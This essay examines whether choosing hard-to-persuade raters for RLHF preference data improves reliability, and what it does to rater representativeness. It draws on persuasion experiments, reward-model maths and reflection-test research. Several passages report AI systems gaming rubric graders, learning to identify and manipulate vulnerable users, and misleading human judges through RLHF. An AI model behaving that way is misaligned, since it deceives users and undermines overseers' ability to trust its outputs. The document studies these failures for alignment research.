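# Selecting hard-to-persuade raters for preference data, and what it costs in representativeness

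## Preference data and the proposal to choose raters who are hard to persuade

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train models to give answers that people prefer, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the judgments are raters, also called annotators or labelers. Many are contractors, so a developer or its supplier has to decide whom to hire and whose judgments to keep.

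One proposal is to collect preference judgments only from people who are hard to persuade. Current AI systems can argue people into false beliefs, and a rater who believes a false answer will record it as the better one. But people who are hard to persuade may also differ from everyone else in background, politics and values. A model that learns only from their judgments also learns their preferences, including on questions where persuasion isn't a problem.

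### From one choice to a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human text. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased speech. Later training adds human judgments in the form of choices between responses.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a choice with a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks the assistant why. One answer tells the user to see a doctor now and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another also recommends a doctor, but adds that the doctor will surely make the user feel better soon. A third says the user is in perfect health and recommends rest and sleep. A rater's preference depends on how she ranks accuracy, referral to experts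 and sparing the patient anxiety, all of which are reasonable to want. If she compares the two answers that recommend a doctor and picks the gentler one, the record contains the question, both answers and her pick, but not her reasons.

From many such records the developer trains a reward model, which predicts the answer that raters would favour. The standard formula gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

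P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer leads by one point, the probability that a rater prefers it rises to 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The scores come only from training, which adjusts them until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward therefore measures predicted rater approval, and the formula doesn't distinguish whether raters approve of an answer because it is right or because it sounds right.

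In the last step, the language model generates answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that score well for reasons other than quality.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this procedure to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The comparisons covered some 33,000 prompts. Raters afterwards preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues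 acknowledge that the model had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

### Where human judgments still enter training

AI systems now do much of the grading that contractors did in 2022, partly for practical reasons. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training computationally and logistically infeasible. The recipes that developers published in 2025 and 2026 still use human judgments at several points.

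Crowd workers still make direct comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks for which the company engages them. Other developers reuse older data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained largely on two existing collections of human preferences, together with synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an openly available reward model and no new human labels. A stricter rule for hiring raters today does not change the judgments in older collections, so whatever selection shaped those collections still affects every model that later draws on them.

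People also write the standards that AI systems grade by. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a grader, often another language model, awards points against it. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, describes an emergency physician who works through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories. Mercor's experts consult others in their field to write a rubric, then use it to grade a model's answers. Other developers also automate rubric writing. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model that generates rubrics is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report that human raters preferred above the one they rejected. Only this part of its reward rests directly on human comparisons. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two types of reward model, and adds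 answers written by human experts as examples of style and quality.

Finally, people check the AI graders, and sometimes very few people do so. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking*, two of the paper's authors regraded answers from 24 points in training, using the AI grader's rubrics. Their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement is close, but both people had built the study. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a reference panel of AI graders calibrated to medical and science experts. Arrangements like these use a small number of human judgments to check or calibrate a large number of automatic ones, so it matters more which humans are chosen.

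Developers publish little about how they choose raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found a reasonably full account for InstructGPT but no further information for GPT-4 and later work. The passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card covers fair pay and safe working practices but gives no selection criteria.

### Why persuasion matters

A rater can approve of an answer because it is right or because it convinced her, and the preference data look the same in both cases. Suppose a user asks why they are tired, and the question has no clear answer. A rater compares an honest statement of uncertainty with a fluent explanation that blames a particular vitamin deficiency. If she cannot check the explanation, she may well prefer it. If raters prefer such explanations even slightly more often than not, the reward model scores confident explanations higher,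 and training then makes them more common in answers to questions no rater saw.

As early as 2019, Ziegler and colleagues warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that "our models are incentivized to exploit idiosyncracies of the labeling process", and that evaluation by the same raters would not expose it. A model can do this without intending to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) observed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

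The clearest recent demonstrations involve AI graders. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers, as training went on, increasingly included claims to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation it required. The grader could give such answers high marks. Late in training, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric score could no longer be used to rank them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a related pattern even with stronger graders, in which answers became more complete but less factually correct.

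These results show that models learn to exploit a grader's weak points during training. Human raters may not have the same weak points, but they certainly have some. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants who received no feedback on their answers were persuaded by a consistently wrong AI adviser 48% of the time. Raters often get no feedback either, since many comparisons have no answer key.

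### From superforecasters to "superjudges"

Irving and Askell made an early case for choosing judges by ability. They were writing mainly about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method works only if honest argument is the winning strategy, which depends on the judge. A judge who can follow an argument and correct her own biases would reward honest debaters, but the best strategy with a weaker judge might be to exploit her biases. Irving and Askell's intuition was that debate improves judgment if the judge's ability is above some threshold and worsens it otherwise, but they did not know on which side of the threshold people fall.

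Irving and Askell proposed a search for "superjudges", and forecasting research gave them reason to hope it would succeed. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who stayed accurate for years. The project's results also support training and teamwork. The superforecasters' skill could be traced to particular methods, and it improved with practice and when they worked in teams. Brief training helped ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Irving and Askell accordingly wrote of finding, training or assembling superjudges, while screening raters can only find them.

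Good preference judges are also harder to identify than good forecasters. The project could find its best forecasters by checking whether their forecasts came true, but many preference comparisons never get a definitive answer. Irving and Askell saw this problem and recommended starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. They asked whether good judges can be told from bad ones at all, and suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts. They also warned that it was not obvious that good filters exist, and that any filter would need careful scrutiny for the bias it might bring into the choice of judges.

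### Three kinds of screen

The simplest screen is a trait questionnaire, in which candidates rate statements about themselves and are scored on a disposition such as scepticism or need for cognition (the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking). A similar screen, the cognitive reflection test, uses short trick problems to see whether a person checks a tempting first answer. Both cost little to run. The reflection test measures a style of thinking, but the questionnaire relies on a candidate's own account of it, and an applicant who wants the job can guess which answers the employer would like.

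Even an honest self-report may not predict how a rater behaves. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied people who ranked stocks with the help of an AI system that tailored its arguments to them. Participants could recognise what the AI was doing and still move their rankings towards its recommendation. Those who rated their own expertise highly moved their rankings less, yet reported more moral trust in the AI. The study concludes that scepticism and behavioural resistance "are not equivalent". Jones and colleagues report that people with a high need for cognition were best able to resist persuasion, so questionnaires may provide some information. But resistance means a low tendency to change one's judgment in response to arguments, sound or unsound, so stubborn people are resistant too.

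A behavioural test directly observes whether people are persuaded. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments to study trust in AI advisers, but the procedure could easily be adapted to screen raters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence. The questions were hard enough that an earlier group of students had averaged 47% correct, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI system instructed to argue for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. They then answered again, and the researchers recorded whether they had adopted the AI's answer and how much their confidence had changed.

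A screen needs to include arguments for both true and false claims. Suppose two candidates each start with ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and an AI argues against every answer. The first keeps nine right answers and accepts one correction, finishing with ten right. The second keeps seven and accepts eight corrections, finishing with fifteen. A test containing only misleading arguments would favour the first candidate because she rarely changes her answers. The second shows discernment, the ability to accept sound arguments for true claims and resist arguments for false ones. A behavioural test can measure discernment, but only on questions with known answers. Irving and Askell asked whether a judge's ability in one domain carries over to others. A screen built on physics puzzles assumes that it does if the raters it selects go on to compare answers about grief or immigration.

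The third option, a credential or other proof of expertise, is already a large business. CNN reported that tens of thousands of experts work with Mercor. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an AI avatar interviews applicants to such platforms by video, assessing the technical depth of their answers and recording their hesitations and words per minute. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. A credential certifies knowledge, which protects a rater when she can recognise a claim as false. A physician, for example, will not fall for an invented drug interaction as easily as a layperson. But a credential does not measure resistance or discernment outside the field. Irving and Askell noted that expertise in a subject may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate, and that expert political forecasters may even do worse than non-experts.

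### How OpenAI screened the InstructGPT raters

None of these screens would be the first to shape preference data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues recruited candidates through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose among them on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, meaning toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise likely to arouse strong negative feelings;
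- agreement with the researchers' own rankings of answers by overall quality;
- the quality of the candidate's own replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7;
- the candidate's statement of the topics or cultural groups for which she felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on each of the two agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The final choice of raters was subjective. OpenAI used the self-assessment instead of selecting raters by demographics, which it said it could not do for legal reasons.

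The screen selected people who took care with sensitive material and whose judgments matched the researchers'. It did not select for resistance to persuasion. Agreement with a knowledgeable researcher is some evidence of accuracy on factual questions, but on questions of taste or politics it is evidence of similarity to the researcher.

Ouyang and colleagues made a preliminary check by hiring a second group of raters from the same suppliers without a screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters, which is mildly reassuring about representativeness. They also agreed with each other slightly more often (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters), so there is no sign that screening made judgments more consistent. But the difference in quality between the two models was large enough for most people to see. Ouyang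 and colleagues called for more work on broader groups of users and on cases where people disagree about what the model should do.

Screening raters for resistance to persuasion therefore raises two questions: whether it makes the judgments more reliable, and whether it changes whose judgments they are. Both apply to the tired user's question. A rater with better discernment should be quicker to reject an assurance of perfect health given without an examination, which is unfounded however warmly the assistant words it. But there may be no error to detect when raters compare the blunt referral with the gentle one. If the people who pass the screen happen to mind bluntness less than other people do, the reward model will favour the blunt referral, which mentions a brain tumour.

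## How much protection the selection gives

Selecting hard-to-persuade raters makes preference data more reliable only if those raters make fewer mistakes. A lower persuasion rate is not enough to show this, because the rate includes both raters persuaded into a mistake and raters persuaded to correct one.

### Holding out and being right

Suppose an AI disputes a rater's answer to a question with a known solution. There are four possible outcomes:

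| | Rater yields | Rater holds |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI's claim is true** | She corrects a mistake | She keeps a mistake |
| **The AI's claim is false** | She gives up a right answer | She keeps a right answer |

A resistant rater tends to keep her position in both rows, while a discerning rater tends to keep hers only in the bottom row. Let T be the share of true claims a rater yields to, and F the share of false claims she yields to. Her discernment is T − F.

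A test that uses only misleading arguments measures F but not T, so a rater who never changes her mind gets a perfect score. But her T is also zero, so when she is wrong about a question, she will mark down the right answer however well the assistant explains it, and the reward model will learn her mistake.

How much that costs depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. If it is right in a share p of their disputes, the rater's accuracy afterwards is:

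accuracy = p × T + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

When the AI is right half the time, this comes to 50% plus half her discernment, so a rater who never yields and a rater who always yields both end up at 50%. If a screen lowers T and F by five percentage points each, accuracy changes by 5 × (1 − 2p) points. That is a gain of three points if the AI is right in a fifth of the disputes, no change if it is right in half, and a loss of three points if it is right in four fifths. Yielding less often, whether the AI is right or wrong, therefore improves accuracy when the AI is usually wrong in disputes and reduces it when the AI is usually right.

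### Four experiments with known answers

The experiments by Jones and colleagues used questions with an answer key, so they show both kinds of yielding. One question asks which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forward. Another asks when a jar is half full if a sourdough starter doubles daily and fills it on day 10 (the answer is day 9). Each participant had five conversations with an adviser, and the first four gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, an unhelpful one never did, and a mixed one did so half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always contradicted the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

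| Experiment | Participants | Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Share who adopted the AI's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they were unsure of | Yes | Helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | One they were unsure of | No | Helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | 203 of 420 students | The right answer they were surest of | Yes, for some | Helpful 67%, unhelpful 21% |
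| 3 (conversations only) | As above | As above | No, for the others | Helpful 38%, unhelpful 48% |
| 4 (AI advisers only) | 140 US adults | One they were fairly sure of | Yes | Helpful 90%, mixed 55% |

In Experiment 1, participants showed no discernment on the final question. They yielded to 76% of true claims and 82% of false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula above predicts a final accuracy of 47%. Jones and colleagues found the same figure, compared with 51% before the conversation, even though talking to the AI had made participants much more confident.

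Experiment 3 largely rules out the explanation that the questions were too hard for anyone to have a view worth defending. Its participants began with a correct answer and 95% confidence in it, and the researchers estimated that about 3% would switch by chance at that level of confidence. Among those who had received no feedback, an AI that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still talked 48% out of the answer. The other 217 students saw only a hint that named an answer without giving a reason. After a hint, 17% of participants adopted the false answer, compared with 42% after a conversation.

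In Experiment 4, some participants played the adviser, and GPT-5 replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5 as the AI adviser. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the final question, participants yielded to 65% of true claims and 33% of false ones when a person was arguing, compared with 78% and 63% when the AI was. Discernment, the gap between those two rates, was 32 points against human advisers and 15 against the AI. The 15-point figure narrowly missed statistical significance, and there were too few conversations to establish that the two gaps differ. If the difference is real, a test in which people do the persuading would overstate how well a candidate can tell true claims from false ones when a model is arguing.

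### What confidence and feedback do

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Participants' confidence before the conversation mattered much more when they were right. Among people who began with the right answer, the model fitted to the data predicts that 82% yield when they are 50% confident and 60% when they are 90% confident. Among people who began with the wrong answer, the prediction falls only from 83% to 77%. People who are 50% confident therefore yield to true and false claims about equally often, while people who are 90% confident are more discerning and yield to true claims 17 points more often than to false ones.

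A developer could not exploit this effect by hiring confident people. Confidence helps on questions where a person knows something, and that varies from question to question for the same person. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with 90% confidence or more, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The effect also depended on conversation. After hints alone, even very confident participants were as easily moved away from the truth as towards it. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion exposes contradictions in a false position. Most preference comparisons fall somewhere between hints and conversation, since a rater reads a full argument but often cannot question it.

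Feedback had the largest effect in the experiments. In Experiment 3, which assigned feedback at random, persuasion by the unhelpful AI was 48% without feedback and 21% with it. Without feedback, participants sometimes noticed that a claim was wrong and were not persuaded, but they trusted the same adviser just as much on the final question. Even with feedback, people's behaviour did not always match their opinion of the adviser. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants sided with the unhelpful AI on the final question, although the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 in the survey that followed.

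Feedback can also make people more likely to believe a false claim. The final claim in Experiment 3 was always false, yet participants adopted it 67% of the time after seeing the helpful AI proved right four times, compared with 38% for those who met the same AI without feedback. People learn from feedback whether to trust the source, so if a model was accurate on every question raters could check, they would be more likely to believe it when it misled them on the others.

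### What a top-quarter cutoff would gain

The result most relevant to screening comes from a questionnaire that participants completed at the end of Experiments 1 to 3. It measured susceptibility to persuasion on ten subscales, including need for cognition. Jones and colleagues found that a participant one standard deviation higher in need for cognition was 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer. None of the other nine subscales had an association that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

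Suppose a developer tests a large group of applicants and keeps the top quarter. If the trait follows a normal distribution, the people kept average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. At 3.9 points per standard deviation, a rough estimate of the reduction is about 5 points. Keeping only the top tenth raises the average to 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the estimated reduction to about 7 points. To fill a team of 40 raters, the size of InstructGPT's, the developer would need 160 applicants under the first rule and 400 under the second. The difference in reduction between the two rules is less than two points.

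In Experiment 3, the top-quarter rule would have lowered persuasion by the unhelpful AI from 48% to 43%. Feedback lowered it to 21%, a reduction more than five times as large. In Experiment 2, which used questions people were unsure of, the rule would have lowered persuasion from 89% to 84%.

The five-percentage-point gain matters most to the trained model on questions where raters are almost evenly divided. Suppose, for simplicity, that each percentage is the share of raters who record the false answer as the better one. Under the standard reward formula, a share of 89% gives the false answer a reward 2.1 higher than the true answer's, and 84% still gives it a reward 1.7 higher, so training would favour the false answer with either group of raters. But if the screen moves the share from 52% to 47%, the true answer takes a narrow lead.

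The estimate rests on several assumptions that could fail:

- **The association may be weaker than it looks.** The analysis was exploratory. After correction for the ten subscales, the link with changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009) but the link with adopting the adviser's answer just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054). Even the uncorrected p-value implies a range of roughly 1.5 to 8.4 points for the top-quarter gain.
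- **The effect may not be linear.** The calculation assumes that each step up the scale brings the same benefit, including at the very top, where there were few participants.
- **The participants were unusual.** All of them were psychology students at one American university. They filled in the scale after the conversations, when some had just learned how often an AI had fooled them, and none of them was applying for a job that depended on the result.
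- **The figure measures resistance.** The analysis adjusts for whether the adviser was right and then gives a single effect for true and false claims together. If need for cognition lowers both kinds of yielding equally, then in the final conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, where the AI was right about half the time, the five points would have left accuracy unchanged.

The selection could plausibly do better than that. Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition were less willing to work through the AI's dense counterarguments, and people who do work through an argument should be better at judging whether it is good. This remains a conjecture until someone reports the effect on true and false claims separately.

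Self-rated expertise was a worse predictor of resistance to persuasion. Participants who said they knew more physics, logic or probability gave more accurate and more confident first answers in those subjects, but they were no harder to persuade afterwards. In probability they were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about physicists or doctors, but it is a reason not to rely on applicants' own claims of expertise.

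### Who resists in other experiments

Studies of conspiracy beliefs test the opposite case, because the AI in them usually argues for the truth. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against it. In the second of their two experiments, average belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. The effect persisted through almost every change the researchers made, such as telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. It shrank sharply only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument.

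The researchers found no significant variation in how far beliefs moved by education, religiosity, age or party, all characteristics an employer might think of using to select raters. For each of these, the data favoured no difference by about three to one or more. Education came closest to significance (p = 0.056). Belief fell about 2 points more for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but even people well below average in trust moved 10.7 points more than the comparison group. Screening for distrust of AI would select people who are somewhat harder to move, and in this setting most of the movement it reduced would have been correction of mistaken beliefs.

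A further analysis used data from an earlier conspiracy experiment whose participants completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise one's beliefs when the evidence goes against them. The AI's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation higher on that scale. The evidence is thin, since participants answered the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation and the statistical support was weak. Still, it suggests that a screen that simply rewards resistance to persuasion might reject the people who respond best to good evidence.

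The need-for-cognition result and this one are consistent if thoughtful people yield less to bad arguments and more to good ones, but they concern different traits, measured in different people on different subjects. Such patterns can also easily arise by chance. In the second experiment of the same work, the AI's effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men (p = 0.003), but Costello and colleagues then found no such difference in their first experiment or in either of two earlier ones. The need-for-cognition result had a similar uncorrected p-value, 0.005.

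Political questions are closer to the subjects on which raters disagree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed listeners' views on British policy questions more than ordinary people, champion debaters or professional canvassers did. Of the 14 listener characteristics they tested, only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue affected the size of the AI's lead after correction for multiple tests. The lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable listeners and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. This is weaker evidence about screening than it appears to be, because a listener who resisted AI and human persuaders equally well would not change the AI's lead.

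More worryingly, when listeners in the same experiments were asked afterwards how far their partner had "lied or made things up", their ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The number of checkable claims in the conversation predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. For a developer worried about persuasion, this suggests that the length of the answers matters as well as the choice of raters.

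An earlier and larger project also provides more evidence about messages than about listeners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 language models. The AI moved people who initially disagreed with its position by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants in general, perhaps partly because those who disagreed had further to move. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven comparisons of AI and human persuaders and tested whether the model, the format of the conversation or the subject explained why the results varied. Researchers studying AI persuasion have mostly examined what makes a message work, so a developer who wants to know which people resist persuasion has little evidence beyond a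 few secondary analyses.

### Why averages may understate the gain

The best argument for the screen is that training does not respond only to averages. A model that can detect which people are easy to manipulate can treat them differently from everyone else. That may justify the screen even though the five-point reduction seems small and screening may change whose preferences the model learns.

Suppose 2 users in every 100 always approve of a manipulative answer, while the other 98 approve of it 10% of the time. All of them approve of an honest answer 70% of the time. A model that treats all users alike does far better by being honest, since manipulation would win approval only 11.8% of the time. But if something in the conversation reveals who the two users are, the model gets the most approval by manipulating them and being honest with the rest. This raises its overall approval only from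 70% to 70.6%, so an average would barely show the change. Removing those two users from the training data removes the reward for manipulation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models, now several generations old, on approval from users simulated by language models. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards the others. The experiment shows that training can produce this targeting. Because the users were simulated, it does not show how many real raters are as vulnerable, or how easily a model could identify them.

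A screen might remove many of the most gullible 2% of a population. If they score, on average, one standard deviation below the population mean in need for cognition, fewer than 1 in 20 of them would pass a top-quarter cutoff, and their share of the raters would fall from 2% to about 0.4%. That would be a much larger benefit than one would expect from the five-point average. But the link between extreme gullibility and low need for cognition is a guess. Jones and colleagues estimated an average effect across students, and the most gullible 2% may have little in common apart from their gullibility.

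Targeting also requires information about the person judging the model. When contractors compare answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, the prompt contains no information about which contractor will read the reply. A rater who has the conversation herself, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up, reveals much more. The argument for screening out gullible people is therefore stronger for live conversations and user feedback than for comparisons on a fixed set of prompts.

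In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues partly tested targeting on real listeners. They gave some models information about the listener, including age, party and ideology, and in one version trained the system on it. Across all methods, personalization increased the persuasive effect by only about 0.4 points on average, and never by more than 1. But the models were adapting their arguments to listeners and had no opportunity to learn which listeners were worth deceiving.

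There is better evidence for a more general worry, that training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), also with models that are now old. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models persuaded the judges more often but did not solve the tasks better. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

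Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2025 political experiments, using a more direct method. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the highest-scoring one. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The scoring did not consider accuracy, and the most persuasive replies tended to be slightly less accurate. With the leading commercial models of the time, the gain in persuasion was much smaller.

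These experiments show that selecting for approval or persuasion can reduce accuracy. None of them compares a model trained on preferences from screened raters with one trained on preferences from unscreened raters, so they don't show whether screening prevents this loss.

### Shared blind spots

Screening can make raters harder to persuade on average and still create a majority who prefer a particular kind of bad answer. Training would then reward the model for giving that kind of answer, even if it rarely fooled the average rater on the average question.

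In a hypothetical group of 100 raters, 40 fall for flattery, another 40 fall for a long list of impressive but false figures, and 20 fall for neither. Each trick loses because 60 raters mark it down. If a developer screens out everyone who falls for flattery, 40 of the remaining 60 raters, or two thirds, fall for the false figures. Average susceptibility to the two tricks drops from 40% to 33%, about as large an improvement as expected from the top-tenth cutoff. Yet the reward model now favours false figures, which it did not do when raters with different weaknesses outvoted each other's mistakes.

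The numbers are invented, but the experiments suggest what such a weakness could look like. Jones and colleagues sorted the advisers' tactics into categories. Participants were more likely to be persuaded when the AI flattered them in its first message, which a wary rater may learn to discount. They were also more likely to be persuaded when the AI made misleading statements, such as a true fact that leaves out what matters. If careful readers share a blind spot, it is likely to be misleading statements, which are hard to spot even for people looking for them. Two trained coders who read the same conversations agreed less about misleading statements than about any other tactic.

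Newer models may also rely on different tactics. When arguing for false answers, GPT-4.5 used misleading statements in 66% of conversations and GPT-5 in 84%. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. A behavioural screen built around GPT-4.5 would therefore have selected partly for resistance to flattery, which GPT-5 seldom used. A developer would have to renew the test for each model it trained, and the model would keep changing during training.

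Nobody has shown that raters high in need for cognition share a weakness that training would exploit. As with targeting, this could happen, and how often it does depends on how much the chosen raters' errors overlap. To measure this, a developer could collect the same number of judgments from a screened group and from a random sample of applicants, train one model on each set, and have both models answer questions with known solutions. New raters from both groups would then judge the answers. If the screen works, both groups should accept fewer false answers from the model trained on screened raters than from the other model. If the model trained on screened raters has learned to exploit their shared weakness, new raters who pass the screen should accept its false answers more often than people who would have failed it.

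## Who passes the screen: cognitive style, distrust of AI and expertise

When some groups pass a screen more often than others, the screen changes whose preferences the model learns. The size of the change depends on both the average gap between groups and the cutoff, because even a small gap in averages produces a larger imbalance among the top few percent. Most of the evidence on these gaps comes from psychologists and pollsters who asked similar questions of people who are not raters.

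### Reflection tests

The psychologist Shane Frederick's cognitive reflection test, published in 2005, has three problems, each with an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the candidate has to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Scores range from 0 to 3.

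Men score higher on cognitive reflection tests on average. *Sex Differences in Cognitive Reflection* (Otero, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) combined 112 samples with a total of 66,109 people and found a gap of 0.39 standard deviations on tests made up of arithmetic problems. The gap was only 0.10 on verbal tests, whose trick questions need no calculation (25 samples, 9,916 people). One such question is what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place (second, not first).

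If equal numbers of men and women apply and scores follow a normal distribution, the two gaps have quite different effects on the pool:

| Type of test | Gap between men and women | Women among the top quarter | Women among the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.39 | 38% | 33% |
| Verbal | 0.10 | 47% | 46% |

The gender gap on arithmetic tests is well established, but its cause is less clear. *Are there gender differences in cognitive reflection?* (2018) found that mathematical reasoning and maths anxiety mediated the difference among students, with no statistically significant direct effect of gender remaining. *Gender Gap in Cognitive Reflection* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which a large difference remained after researchers controlled for features of the test and the test-takers. Both findings could be true if those controls did not capture maths anxiety.

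Otero and colleagues recommend verbal tests for hiring. They also know of no study that checks whether reflection scores predict later performance equally well for men and women. The conspiracy experiments gave no consistent sign that women are easier to persuade, so an arithmetic screen could reduce women's share of the raters from half to a third without removing the people who are easiest to mislead.

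Verbal tests are less reliable than arithmetic tests, so luck plays a larger part in who passes them. Their average reliability, measured by how closely answers to different items correlate, is 0.60, compared with 0.70 for arithmetic tests.

Education also seems to matter. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, analysed 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries and found that students did better than other people. They found more tentative evidence that exposure to the test over the years affected scores, and this result comes only from the online studies. Raters are often online workers, some of whom will have seen the bat-and-ball question many times, and anyone else can look up the answer. Paying people for correct answers made no difference, which suggests that applicants cannot gain much by trying harder.

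Familiarity with the test may also explain some of the differences by age. *The cognitive reflection test and students' achievements in mathematics and physics* cites several studies in which older students did better than younger ones, perhaps because they already knew the test or were better at suppressing a first answer. These studies compared students with each other, so they don't show how a 60-year-old applicant would do.

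These findings may not apply to a need-for-cognition questionnaire, which contains no arithmetic, so the gap between men and women could be smaller. The experiments in which Jones and colleagues linked the trait to resistance can't show how large the gap is in the wider public, because the participants were too alike. In the largest experiment, 342 of the 420 students were women and the average age was 21. A developer using the questionnaire would have to compare scores across groups of its own applicants.

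### Religion and politics

People who do well on reflection tests tend to be less religious. In the studies that Otero and colleagues review, test scores correlated with religious and paranormal beliefs at between −0.15 and −0.33. With a correlation of −0.15, the more religious half of applicants would make up 42% of those who pass a top-quarter cutoff. With −0.33, they would make up 33%. The range covers both kinds of belief, so the correlation for religion alone could lie anywhere within it.

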